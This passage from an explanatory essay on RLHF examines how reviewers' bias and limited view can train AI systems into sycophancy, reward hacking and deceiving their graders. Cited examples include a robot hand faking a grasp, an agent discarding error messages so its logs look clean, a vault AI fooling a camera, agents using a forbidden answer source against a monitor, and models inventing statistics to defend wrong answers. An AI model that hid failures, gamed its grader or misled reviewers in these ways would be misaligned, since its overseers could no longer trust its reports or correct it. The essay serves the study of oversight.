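Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop the amplification. It subtracts a penalty from every plan that accepts a false premise:

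$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the worked example with $\beta = 1$, the penalty is 0.41 points, which lowers the share of plans that accept the premise from 39% back to 30%. The resulting planner is provably the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF planner among all planners that accept the premise no more often than the starting planner. The penalty only prevents an increase, so 30% of plans still accept the premise.

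They did not test the penalty, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. The penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement and a set of requests whose premises the developer knows to be false. A hospital that knew its brief was wrong about the allergy format would correct the brief, so the penalty could help there only if what the planner learned from known mistakes carried over to unknown ones.

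### Tests of the theory

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement. In their prompts, a user either added a wrong guess to a factual question or challenged the first answer with "Are you sure?". For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. The researchers scored all 128 with three public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The replies written to support the user had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and the proportion was similar for all three reward models.

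The researchers then applied best-of-N selection to replies from a separate model that had not been told to agree or disagree. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on the others. Both changes were in the direction the theory predicted, even though they had measured the reward gap on another model's replies.

The 30 to 40% figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. Instructions to support a user probably also make a reply warmer and more confident, and the researchers did not control for tone or length, so some of the measured gap may be a preference for an encouraging style. The reward models were also small, but the problem persists in larger and newer ones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found sycophancy in five reward models, four of them at or near the state of the art. They could reduce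 biases about length and expressed uncertainty by removing a single direction from a reward model's activations, but this method did not work for sycophancy.

### How much preference training adds

Shapira and colleagues also compared a model before and after reinforcement learning, and found more sycophancy after. Other comparisons are less consistent. Sharma and colleagues found that using Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies made a model less likely to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But repeating this kind of mistake became more common during Claude 2's own reinforcement learning. The covariance formula is consistent with both results, because the covariance depends on what the starting model writes and the two experiments started from different models.

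In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) present the strongest evidence against blaming preference training for sycophancy. They tested three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Three benchmarks measured whether a model abandoned correct answers under pressure, agreed with users' opinions, and flattered people who asked for advice. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. After the earlier training on example answers, the models' scores were already at least 92% of their later values.

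Even so, the preferred replies in all three models' training data tended to be more sycophantic than the rejected ones, judging by a measure taken from the models' internal activations. The bias that Shapira and colleagues describe seems to be present, but its effect on these models was small and inconsistent. This is roughly what we would expect if the reward favors agreement on a minority of prompts and correction on the rest. It also suggests that the starting share $p$ deserves as much attention as the reviewers' bias.

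There are two reasons not to dismiss preference training altogether. The models are small, and frontier models wrote a sizable portion of their example answers. Those frontier models had themselves been through preference training, so the small models may have picked up human preferences at the earlier stage by copying their answers. Yang and colleagues say their evaluation cannot identify such an influence.

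Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for replacing human judgments with explicit rules or AI graders. This would remove reviewers' bias only if the replacement didn't have the same bias. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) reports a case in which it did. Gemma, an open model from Google, compared replies using Anthropic's written constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

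Grading instructions can also reward agreement by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as supportiveness, that tended to make graders favor sycophantic replies, then had a language model write checklists for them. The checklist for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 steps of training, models graded for these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models graded for the opposite values. The gap was small but had grown throughout training. With 20 randomly chosen values, inappropriate agreement was sometimes higher and sometimes lower than with their opposites.

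### Plans that accept a mistaken brief

Most of this evidence comes from chat replies, where the user usually states an opinion, but someone who writes a mistaken brief may mention the false assumption only in passing, or not at all. The closest match in the research is what *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls accepting framing, where a reply adopts a problematic premise instead of challenging it. In the paper's example, someone who narrowly avoided being hit by a car while longboarding asks how to become more fearless, and the model offers tips. Across about 3,000 requests for advice, eight language models accepted the user's framing 90% of the time on average, compared with 60% for human advisers.

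In the preference datasets examined, the preferred replies were more validating and less direct than the rejected ones, but no more likely to accept the user's framing. If the same holds for plans, reviewers' bias isn't the main problem. If 90% of plans accept the user's framing before training, the two-group formula shows that giving those plans a relative weight of 1.5 raises their share only to 93%. With equal weights, the share stays at 90% however strong the optimization pressure is. Training would then make the planner better at what reviewers reward without changing how often it accepts false premises.

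Reviewers of plans may have stronger reasons than reviewers of advice to prefer agreement to correction. Correcting the hospital's brief adds two weeks to the schedule, and the reviewers of recovery plans described earlier favored speed over thoroughness. To accept the correction, the reviewer must also believe the planner over a colleague's written statement.

It may also matter whether the reviewer wrote the brief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophancy when the person who writes a request also grades the replies. Someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer replies that agree with it, while an independent grader may not hold that belief. They do not test this conjecture in the paper.

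The other studies provide only indirect evidence about the effect of authorship. Chatbot Arena voters judge replies to their own prompts, and they showed by far the strongest preference for agreement with invalid moral claims. But the three datasets also differ in topics, annotators and the models that wrote the replies, so the comparison can't isolate that effect. Some of the crowd workers in Sharma and colleagues' study preferred the agreeing replies even though they had not stated the misconceptions themselves. A direct test would have both prompt authors and strangers grade the same replies.

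At the hospital, the manager who wrote the brief may well also approve the plan. Even if the conjecture is right, handing the plan to someone else would help only if that person didn't share the manager's mistake.

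## Flaws the reviewer cannot observe

A manager who approves a plan because it repeats a mistake in the brief could find the mistake by looking up how the two systems store allergies. Other flaws don't appear in anything the reviewer sees. Suppose the hospital's planner submits its plan with the log of a trial run, and the conversion script drops every allergy entry it can't convert and discards the error messages. The log then looks exactly like the log of a perfect run, so giving the reviewer a week to study it instead of twenty minutes wouldn't help.

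### A hand in front of the ball

Researchers ran into this problem in early work on RLHF. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's comparisons of short video clips. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and reviewers typically answered within three to five seconds. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the tasks' true reward.

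OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same method, describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball but instead moved between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The reviewers couldn't judge depth from the flat image. Movements that ended in front of the ball got better ratings, so training made them more common, without the robot needing to know anything about cameras or reviewers. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy to estimate.

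Reviewers' limited view also affected what the robots could learn. The standard versions of the robot tasks penalize large torques (turning forces at the joints), but Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty because reviewers can't see torque in a video, so nothing in the comparisons discouraged a robot from straining its motors. This is harmless in a simulator but could wear out a physical robot.

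The instructions told reviewers to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip". Reviewers who couldn't tell which clip was better could say so, and the researchers left that comparison out of the training data. Neither rule discourages a robot from doing things out of view. But in one task, a robot balanced a pendulum that sometimes left the screen, and the instructions said that a visible upright pendulum was better than one the reviewer couldn't see. This amounts to telling reviewers to be suspicious of whatever is hidden, and how suspicious they are can determine what training produces.

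### What reviewers assume about the rest

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out the theory. Let $s$ be everything that happens when a plan runs, $G(s)$ its true value, and $O(s)$ the part the reviewer sees. The reviewer knows that the view is incomplete and holds a belief $B(s' \mid O(s))$, which gives the probability of each possible course of events $s'$ given what is visible. The plan's apparent value is the average over that belief:

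$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

Reviewers compare plans by apparent value, following the Bradley–Terry model. Ordinary RLHF treats their choices as judgments of what really happened, so with unlimited data it learns apparent value, $G_{\text{obs}}$, instead of true value, $G$. It then optimizes the policy $\pi$ (the planner's rule for choosing actions) to maximize average apparent value, $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, although people want to maximize average true value, $J(\pi)$.

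These assumptions are generous to the reviewers, who know exactly how good each outcome would be and whose choices have no bias towards agreement. All their systematic errors come from what they can't see. Lang and colleagues split these errors into overestimation and underestimation:

$$E^+(s) = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)), \qquad E^-(s) = \max(0,\, G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

For a policy $\pi$, $\bar{E}^+(\pi)$ is the average amount by which reviewers overestimate its performance, and $\bar{E}^-(\pi)$ is the average amount by which they underestimate it. $J$ is the policy's actual performance, and $J_{\text{obs}}$ is its performance as it appears to reviewers. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy if its $\bar{E}^+$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$ are both higher, so reviewers overestimate it more and it looks better. It shows *overjustification* if its $\bar{E}^-$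 and $J$ are both lower, so reviewers underestimate it less but it performs worse. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work in detail and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

Their main theorem concerns a policy $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ that is optimal for apparent value but not for true value, and a policy $\pi^*$ that is optimal for true value but not for apparent value. If each course of events always produces the same observations, $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to $\pi^*$. The reason is short. For any policy,

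$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi)$$

The left side is larger for $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ than for $\pi^*$ because $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ looks better but is worse. The right side must therefore be larger too, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation or both. The result also covers methods that train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model.

The theorem compares the trained planner with the best possible one, not with the planner before training. So a planner could improve a great deal under RLHF and still show deceptive inflation in this sense. The theorem also doesn't quantify the size of the errors.

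If reviewers only accept or reject plans, are certain of their verdicts, and value a sound plan at 1 and a flawed one at 0, then $\bar{E}^+$ is $fa$, the share of all plans that are both flawed and accepted. This share can fall even as the false acceptance rate rises. For the invented planner whose flaws became fewer but harder to spot, the false acceptance rate rose from 30% to 40%, while $\bar{E}^+$ fell from 0.12 to 0.08.

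### An agent that discards error messages

One of the paper's examples resembles the hospital's trial run. An agent installs a graphics driver, which earns 1 point. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, software for running computations on graphics chips. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also use a setting that discards error messages during the installation, but a failure hidden this way subtracts 6 points because people dislike not being told.

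The reviewer sees only the log. If CUDA doesn't appear in it, either the agent stopped after the driver (total value 1) or the installation failed silently (total value −5). If the reviewer considers these equally likely, a log without CUDA has an apparent value of −2, which is better than the −4 for a failure that the agent reports.

If the installation succeeds half the time, an agent that logs errors averages (11 − 4)/2 = 3.5 points, and the reviewer's estimate of its average is the same. An agent that discards errors actually averages (11 − 5)/2 = 3.0 points but appears to average (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5. RLHF therefore favors discarding the errors. The table also gives values for a second case, in which the reviewer is more suspicious and the installation rarely works.

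| Policy | True value (50% success, 50% suspicion) | Apparent value | True value (10% success, 90% suspicion) | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, discard errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

Suspicion here is the probability the reviewer gives to a hidden failure after seeing a silent log. Discarding errors looks better to the reviewer than logging them when suspicion is below $5/(5+r)$, where $r$ is how much worse a hidden failure is than a reported one. With $r = 1$, logging looks better only if the reviewer is more than 83% sure that a silent log hides a failure. With $r = 20$, suspicion above 20% is enough. But these thresholds apply only if reviewers know how bad a hidden failure would be, and at the hospital they may not.

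The second case shows that more suspicion isn't always better. The installation will probably fail, so the best policy is to stop after the driver. But stopping produces a silent log, which makes the reviewer suspect the worst. Because a visible failure looks better to the reviewer than silence, RLHF favors attempting the installation with full logging, even though this is 3.5 points worse than stopping. Through the same effect, called overjustification, a hospital planner trained by very suspicious reviewers might add risky steps whose main benefit is a reassuring log.

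In a related example, the software reports only errors, so a silent log can also mean success. If the reviewer is 90% sure that silence means success, RLHF favors skipping the installation. Skipping is worth 1 point but appears worth 5.5, while a real attempt that succeeds half the time is worth 3. By the paper's definitions, skipping counts as both deceptive inflation and overjustification, a term that covers more than its name suggests.

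Lang and colleagues confirmed the calculations without human participants, by training reward models on a simulated reviewer's choices and computing the best policy for each. The examples also assume that reviewers' beliefs do not adjust to match the planner's behavior. If reviewers knew that the agent always attempts the installation and always discards errors, they would read a silent log as a failure, and its apparent value would equal its true value. Lang and colleagues show that apparent and true value match whenever a reviewer knows the exact policy and how the environment works, but they consider such a reviewer unrealistic.

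The word "deceptive" in "deceptive inflation" describes the effect on the reviewer and doesn't imply intent. Both parts of the definition are averages that one could calculate without looking inside the planner. People often write scripts that discard error messages to keep logs short, and a language model could have learned the habit from them. If training strengthens the habit because logs without error messages get better ratings, the planner meets the definition without trying to influence what the reviewer believes.

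### A vault with a camera

Selection can have the same effect without any training of the planner, if the planner searches for plans that will look good. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system controls the vault's many mechanisms, and people watch the diamond through a camera.

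The system includes a model that predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. People rate some of the predicted views to train a reward model. The system then searches for the sequence whose predicted view gets the highest rating. The actions are often too complicated for people to follow, so people judge by the predicted view. A sequence that replaces the diamond with a fake, or makes the camera show a diamond that is no longer there, can get as high a rating as one that stops a thief.

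Searching more sequences doesn't help if the pictures are identical. Suppose, for illustration, that among a million possible sequences, 20 stop the thief and 180 put a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera. If all 200 get the top rating, the search picks one with a photograph 90% of the time. The odds depend on how common each way of producing the picture is, and faking a view may well be easier than stopping a skilled thief.

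In the vault example, unlike the robot hand example, the prediction model must in some form represent the tampering to predict what the camera will show afterward. The system therefore already contains the information that would change the reviewers' minds, but their ratings depend only on the picture.

### Modeling what reviewers believe

One possible remedy is to account for reviewers' limited view when interpreting their feedback. If a developer knows that reviewers believed the robot hand was holding the ball, their approval is evidence that they value holding the ball rather than placing a hand in front of it. Lang and colleagues built this correction into reward learning, assuming that the developer knows exactly what reviewers see and believe. They tested it on four versions of the software examples in which ordinary RLHF did not choose the best policy. The corrected method found the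 best policy in three.

Lang and colleagues acknowledge that one of the three successes was luck, because the feedback was compatible with several reward functions. The same ambiguity explains the failure in the first case in the table. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent discards errors, so the reviewers' choices show only how much they value success on average across the two settings. If they think each setting equally likely, a value of 10 for success in both settings fits their choices exactly as well as 0 for success with logging and 20 for success with errors discarded. A planner trained on the second pair of values would still discard errors, and no number of further comparisons would distinguish the two pairs.

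When no such ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. But people don't hold exact probabilities for every possible course of events in a hospital's computer system. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes a more realistic theory in which reviewers judge a few features, such as whether a program is valid, simple or vulnerable to attack.

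This version also covers flaws that the reviewer can see but doesn't recognize. In one example, a reviewer rates four pieces of code and misses the only security vulnerability among them. The ratings then contain no information about how much the reviewer dislikes vulnerabilities, so a reward function that favors vulnerabilities fits the ratings as well as one that penalizes them. Adding a fifth piece with a vulnerability that the reviewer notices resolves the ambiguity, as long as the developer knows which vulnerabilities the reviewer noticed. For the hospital, this would mean including some plans in which the loss of allergy data is obvious.

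A developer who knew which flaws reviewers had missed could often tell them, so the approach is most useful if a model of reviewers' beliefs also works for plans whose flaws nobody has found. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models. They show that it needn't match the reviewers' own concepts exactly, as long as it can express every combination of values and beliefs that theirs can. This work is theoretical, and they call the practical proposal preliminary.

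### Letting reviewers see more

Developers can improve observation more easily when they know what is missing. The white lines worked because OpenAI had already noticed that the hand wasn't holding the ball. More cameras in the vault would also help, but Christiano, Cotra and Xu don't want to rely on them, because sufficiently complex plans might defeat every sensor and people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

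A forum post, *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, suggests keeping some sensors out of the search and using them only to check the resulting plan. The search then doesn't reward plans for fooling those sensors. This resembles having a new group of reviewers approve a plan that another group selected, and it has a similar weakness, since a plan that fakes the view for one set of sensors may happen to fool the others too.

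Christiano, Cotra and Xu would rather ask the prediction model directly whether the diamond is still there. People can train it to answer such questions in simple cases where they know the truth, but two kinds of model would give the same answers in those cases. One answers from the information inside the prediction model, while the other, which they call a human simulator, gives the answer a person would reach from the video. When a photograph covers the camera, the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe. If the people who write the training answers make mistakes, the human simulator fits the training data better than the other model.

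In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the Alignment Research Center considers how to train a model to report whether a diamond is still in its vault when someone may have tampered with the camera. One person could plan the tampering and supply the correct answers, so that the training data would include cases that fool other people. A model that reasoned as well as possible using human concepts could still pass this training, then miss tampering that exploits physics nobody understands. The center wants a method that works in the worst case, so it counts any plausible failure against a proposal. Its argument doesn't show that real models would become human simulators, which answer as a person would instead of reporting what they know. Its later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes testing whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason, without asking the model anything.

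Experiments with AI agents suggest that a complete record helps only if someone can check it reliably. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to answer questions using a search tool, and also gave them access to a forbidden source of correct answers. When the reward depended only on task success, all three models' use of the forbidden source rose from under 1% to more than 99%. Although this reward did not depend on a person's approval, the flaw was likewise in steps that the reward did not measure.

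The paper's results are more mixed than its claim that training drove deception to nearly 100% on all its tasks. In a role-playing task where agents could conceal mistakes or hidden motives, deception rose for one model and fell for the other two, in one case from 69% to 31%.

With a fixed monitor that read the full record and penalized suspected deception, two of the models still used the forbidden source more than 99% of the time, and the third used it 37% of the time. Use fell to zero when the researchers trained the monitor alongside the agent and had a separate model, the verifier, check the monitor's accusations against the record. They proved that this arrangement works if the penalties are large enough and the verifier's errors small enough that correct reports from the monitor score higher than false ones. When they stopped checking that the evidence quoted in an accusation appeared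 in the record, the verifier approved about half of the unsound accusations, and the agent went back to using the forbidden source almost every time.

The hospital could ask for the conversion script as well as the log. The script would contain the command that discards error messages, but it wouldn't list the allergy entries lost in the trial run, so the reviewer would still have to recognize what the command could hide.

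## Do reviewers accept more wrong answers after RLHF?

Only an experiment with human reviewers can measure how often people catch flaws like the command that discards error messages in the hospital's conversion script, before and after RLHF. The main one so far is by Wen and colleagues, who presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. They were looking for what they call unintended sophistry, in which models become better at convincing people of wrong answers without any developer intending it. They reported that reviewers accepted wrong answers much more often after RLHF. Other researchers later examined the code and found that in two of the three training runs, the model and its grader lacked information they needed.

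The experiment did not involve plans. It used reading questions and programming problems with known answers, so the researchers could measure false acceptance directly.

### How the experiment worked

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of passages that average about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,800 words. Each question had two options, the right answer and the most popular wrong one. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had established the right answers. The model had to choose an option and write an argument for it. The programming problems came from APPS, a benchmark of difficult algorithmic tasks, and the model had to solve them in Python.

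Wen and colleagues used two open 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs. They first trained Llama 2 on 531 examples and DeepSeek-Coder on 2,148, then applied reinforcement learning with three different rewards. The "task-specific" reward model learned from people's judgments of answers to QuALITY questions and of the arguments for those answers. The "general" reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons in Chatbot Arena.

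There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so training used the two-test proxy described earlier. The proxy's correlation with reviewers' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one reviewer and another. True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the verdicts, so it predicted them less well than passing two easy tests did.

The researchers hired 45 freelancers, including teachers, writers and editors, to judge the answers. After a training round they kept 35, dropping people with very low accuracy, particularly those who agreed blindly with the model. They hired 20 people, mostly engineering and computer science students, to judge the programs, and kept 10 after removing those who cheated or tested carelessly. Reviewers had three minutes to judge an answer and could consult the passage. They had ten minutes to judge a program and could write and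 run their own tests. They didn't know which model had produced an output.

Reviewers earned $3 for a right verdict on an answer and $1.50 for a wrong one. For programs, a reviewer who claimed full certainty earned $9 if right and $1 if wrong, one who claimed 75% confidence earned $4 if right and $2 if wrong, and one who chose "unsure" earned $2. Reviewers therefore had a reason to look for the right verdict but little reason to admit doubt, since even a pure guess earned $5 on average if they claimed certainty. This makes the reported confidence levels hard to interpret, as the researchers warn, but the payments didn't favor accepting over rejecting.

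Because the false acceptance rate can rise even as a model improves, Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Their sampling method gave about 100 such questions per comparison. The comparison is especially well controlled for the reading questions. These had only two options, so a model that was wrong both times must have chosen the same wrong answer, and only its argument had changed.

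### What changed after training

Reviewers accepted many more wrong outputs from all three trained models.

| Reward used in training | Change in approval rate | Reviewers' error rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

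Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the experiment, reports a drop of 1.8 percentage points for the general reward model.

After the AI was trained with the task-specific reward model, reviewers misjudged its answers 58.5% of the time, more than the 50% expected from random guessing. About half of the answers were correct, so reviewers must have accepted wrong answers more often than right ones.

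Wen and colleagues don't report how often reviewers accepted right answers, but their other figures allow an estimate. If half of the answers were correct both before and after training, acceptance of right answers fell by roughly 7 to 12 percentage points with the task-specific reward model. With the general reward model, it is unclear from the figures whether acceptance rose or fell.

If the share of correct programs was 35% both before and after RLHF, which is close to the starting model's accuracy, the estimated share of accepted programs that were flawed rose from about 46% to about 60%.

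The increases seem to be spread across most reviewers rather than coming from a few gullible ones. Error rates rose for 71% of reviewers with the task-specific reward model (p = 0.003), 76% with the general one (p = 0.003) and 90% for programs (p = 0.049). The programming result, with only ten reviewers, is the weakest statistically. Reviewers tried at least as hard on the trained model's work. They used the full three minutes on answers from both models, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (an average of 558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

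### How wrong outputs convinced people

Wen and colleagues used the reasons reviewers gave for their verdicts to examine why the trained models' mistakes were harder to catch. Both the starting and the trained models invented evidence, but the starting model's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. In one case, the trained model defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up statistics. The reviewer agreed, writing that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

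Trained models also chose real passages that seemed to support the wrong answer, which could mislead even a reviewer who looked them up. Their arguments were also more consistent, whereas the starting model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which revealed the mistake.

Wrong programs from the trained model often passed all three to five tests that a reviewer wrote, whereas wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the first. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the starting model's passed 58.3%. Yet reviewers found the mistake more easily in the starting model's program, because it had a clear structure with a separate checking function. The trained model's program had hard-to-follow nested loops and conditions, so reviewers relied on their own tests, all of which it passed.

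Training rewarded programs for handling two easy inputs, and reviewers mostly tried other easy inputs. A program that handles those two will usually handle the others. This is a simpler explanation than the researchers' suggestion that the model may have learned to predict reviewers' tests.

The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. This improves the code, but it removes a clue that used to alert reviewers to deeper problems.

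### Training on correctness instead

Wen and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning makes outputs harder to judge regardless of what it rewards. They trained models directly on true correctness, then had people judge outputs for 160 of the 250 questions in each task. Correctness improved, and false acceptance rose much less than with the flawed rewards. Approval rose only slightly or fell.

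The control is evidence that the reward mattered, but the evidence is stronger for programs than for reading questions. Reviewers of programs became more confident and better calibrated. For the reading questions, the reward depended only on the chosen option, so nothing in training improved the arguments. Reviewers often found them unconvincing and answered "unsure", which the researchers counted as not accepting the answer. Reviewers may therefore have accepted wrong answers less often because the arguments stayed weak, rather than because they had become better at recognizing wrong answers.

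### What the model and its grader never saw

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) ran into problems while trying to build on this work, and describe them in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published on ICLR's blog track. They reproduced the reading-question result in simulation, with reward rising and correctness falling slightly. But their trained models each gave a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The original team's released starting model already answered B 88.5% of the time.

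The code suggested an explanation. During reinforcement learning, the model saw at most the first 482 tokens of a story, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions, and for about 86 to 88% of them it judged that they didn't. (With the full stories, GPT-4o answered well over 90% of the questions correctly, so it was a reasonable judge of this.)

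The reward models received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the story, so they couldn't tell a real quotation from an invented one. In most cases, then, the model couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognize it. Training could still make the arguments sound better, but one would expect correctness to stay the same in this setup. The fact that it did is therefore weak evidence about RLHF in general.

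Chandna and colleagues say the original paper doesn't mention these restrictions. An appendix to that paper does leave the story out of the task-specific reward model's listed inputs. But it also leaves the story out of the listed inputs for the model being trained, which was given the beginning of the story, so readers could hardly have worked out from the appendix what each model was given.

Wen and colleagues reported that correctness improved when they rewarded it directly, including on the reading questions. If that run used the same shortened stories, the model could still learn something about which answers tend to be right, perhaps from the wording of the options. The shortened stories would then explain less of why correctness stayed flat after RLHF, and the uninformed reward models would explain more.

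### The corrected run

Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading-question experiment with a general reward model, after giving both models the full stories. Llama 2 couldn't take in enough text, so they switched to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before answering, told the reward model to judge whether the answer was correct, and used prompts that marked whether each quotation actually appeared in the story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

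This shows that training on a learned reward can make answers much more accurate when the grader has something to check them against. No people judged the wrong answers, so it doesn't show that they became easier to spot. The re-run also covered only one of the three settings. Each run took about three days on eight high-end graphics processors, and the researchers had a tight academic budget.

Even if the share of wrong answers that reviewers accepted had risen from 46.7% before training to 70.2% after, as in the original experiment, the improvement in accuracy from 49% to 72% would have outweighed it. Wrong answers that reviewers accepted would have fallen from about 24% of all answers to about 20%.

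It is also unclear how much of the difference came from the missing stories. In another run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but went back to giving the model shortened stories and the grader none. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but reward hacking, which they define as the reward rising while correctness falls, still disappeared. The change of model or prompts must therefore have mattered too, and they didn't test these separately.

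This definition of reward hacking is not very informative here. In the original experiment, correctness fell by only about two points, and a model that is guessing between two options has little room to get worse. The presence or absence of such a small fall is weak evidence about whether the arguments became more convincing, which is what the human experiment measured.

The programming setting had milder problems. About 30 to 35% of the task descriptions exceeded the model's input limit, so the model saw only part of each of these, and its programs could be at most 384 tokens long. A tight limit on program length might encourage dense code that people find hard to read. Still, in a version of the re-analysis posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, the three researchers wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result.

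### The reply

The LessWrong version includes a response from the original team, who say they deliberately used flawed reward models to simulate flawed supervision. They didn't instruct the models to deceive anyone, train them on examples of deception or explicitly reward it, and they argue that an exploitable reward doesn't make the resulting behavior intentional. They also point out that the reward models had quite different flaws from the people who later judged the outputs.

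In defense of their setup's realism, the researchers say that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts even if the leading laboratories can. They left the story out of the reward model's input to represent people who don't have time to check a long document, and they cite earlier studies in which judges couldn't read the whole text. They accept that people may disagree about which misleading behavior counts as intended.

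The reply is convincing about intent, because a badly informed grader can reward misleading arguments even if nobody wanted them. It is less convincing about whether the training was realistic, since the paper presented it as a standard RLHF pipeline with widely accepted rewards, and few readers would take this to include a grader that hadn't seen the text in question. Chandna and colleagues note that the judges in the earlier work also had help that the reward models lacked, including a tool that checked whether quotations were genuine.

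### Is an uninformed grader like a reviewer of plans?

The original team's strongest point is that people often have to judge things they can't check. A plan's reviewer doesn't know how the hospital's two databases behave, which might be equivalent to judging an answer without the story.

The comparison fails for the experiment's own reviewers. They had the story, although in three minutes they could read only perhaps a fifth of it. Before training with the general reward model, they were wrong 40.8% of the time, somewhat better than chance. If half of the answers were correct, they accepted about 65% of right answers and 47% of wrong ones. A reward based on their verdicts would have somewhat favored correct answers, and it would have made inventing quotations risky, because a reviewer could search the story for them. The experiment's reward models could not reliably favor correct answers,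 and they had no way to catch an invented quotation.

A reviewer at the hospital can also check only part of the plan. She can confirm that it includes a backup, and perhaps look up the allergy format in the vendor's manual, but she can't tell from the plan whether the conversion script will fail on records that a retired doctor entered in an unusual way. The grader without the story is a fair comparison for that part, where training can make the plan sound better without making it work better. The corrected run is a better guide for the parts she can check.

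The shortened stories are harder to justify as an imitation of planning. A developer would normally give the planner whatever documents exist. If something important is missing, a planner can ask for it or propose a test, whereas the model in the experiment had to choose an answer and argue for it. But rewarding confident plans could discourage such questions, and a hurried reviewer might prefer a plan without them.

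The human measurements still stand, because reviewers did accept more of these models' wrong outputs while they had the stories in front of them. But the reading-question results no longer support the claims that ordinary RLHF has effects of this size or that it leaves correctness unchanged. The programming result holds up better, because its grader ran real tests and hurried reviewers plausibly rely on a few easy checks. However, that grader was a rule imitating reviewers, so this experiment didn't train a model on the verdicts of the people it later misled either.

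### Graders that can see everything

Experiments with AI judges show that a grader can be fooled even when it has all the information it needs. Wang (2026, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*) trained small language models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using other language models' verdicts as the reward. Each judge saw the full problem and the proposed solution, but not the correct answer. The table shows results for a half-billion-parameter model trained against judges of three sizes from the same family.

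| Size of judge | False acceptance, before → late in training | Model's accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45% → 99% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |

Stronger judges were harder to fool, but the largest of the three still accepted wrong answers roughly three times as often after RLHF. In one wrong solution it accepted, a somewhat larger model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The Friday-night plan similarly has one bad step among several good ones.

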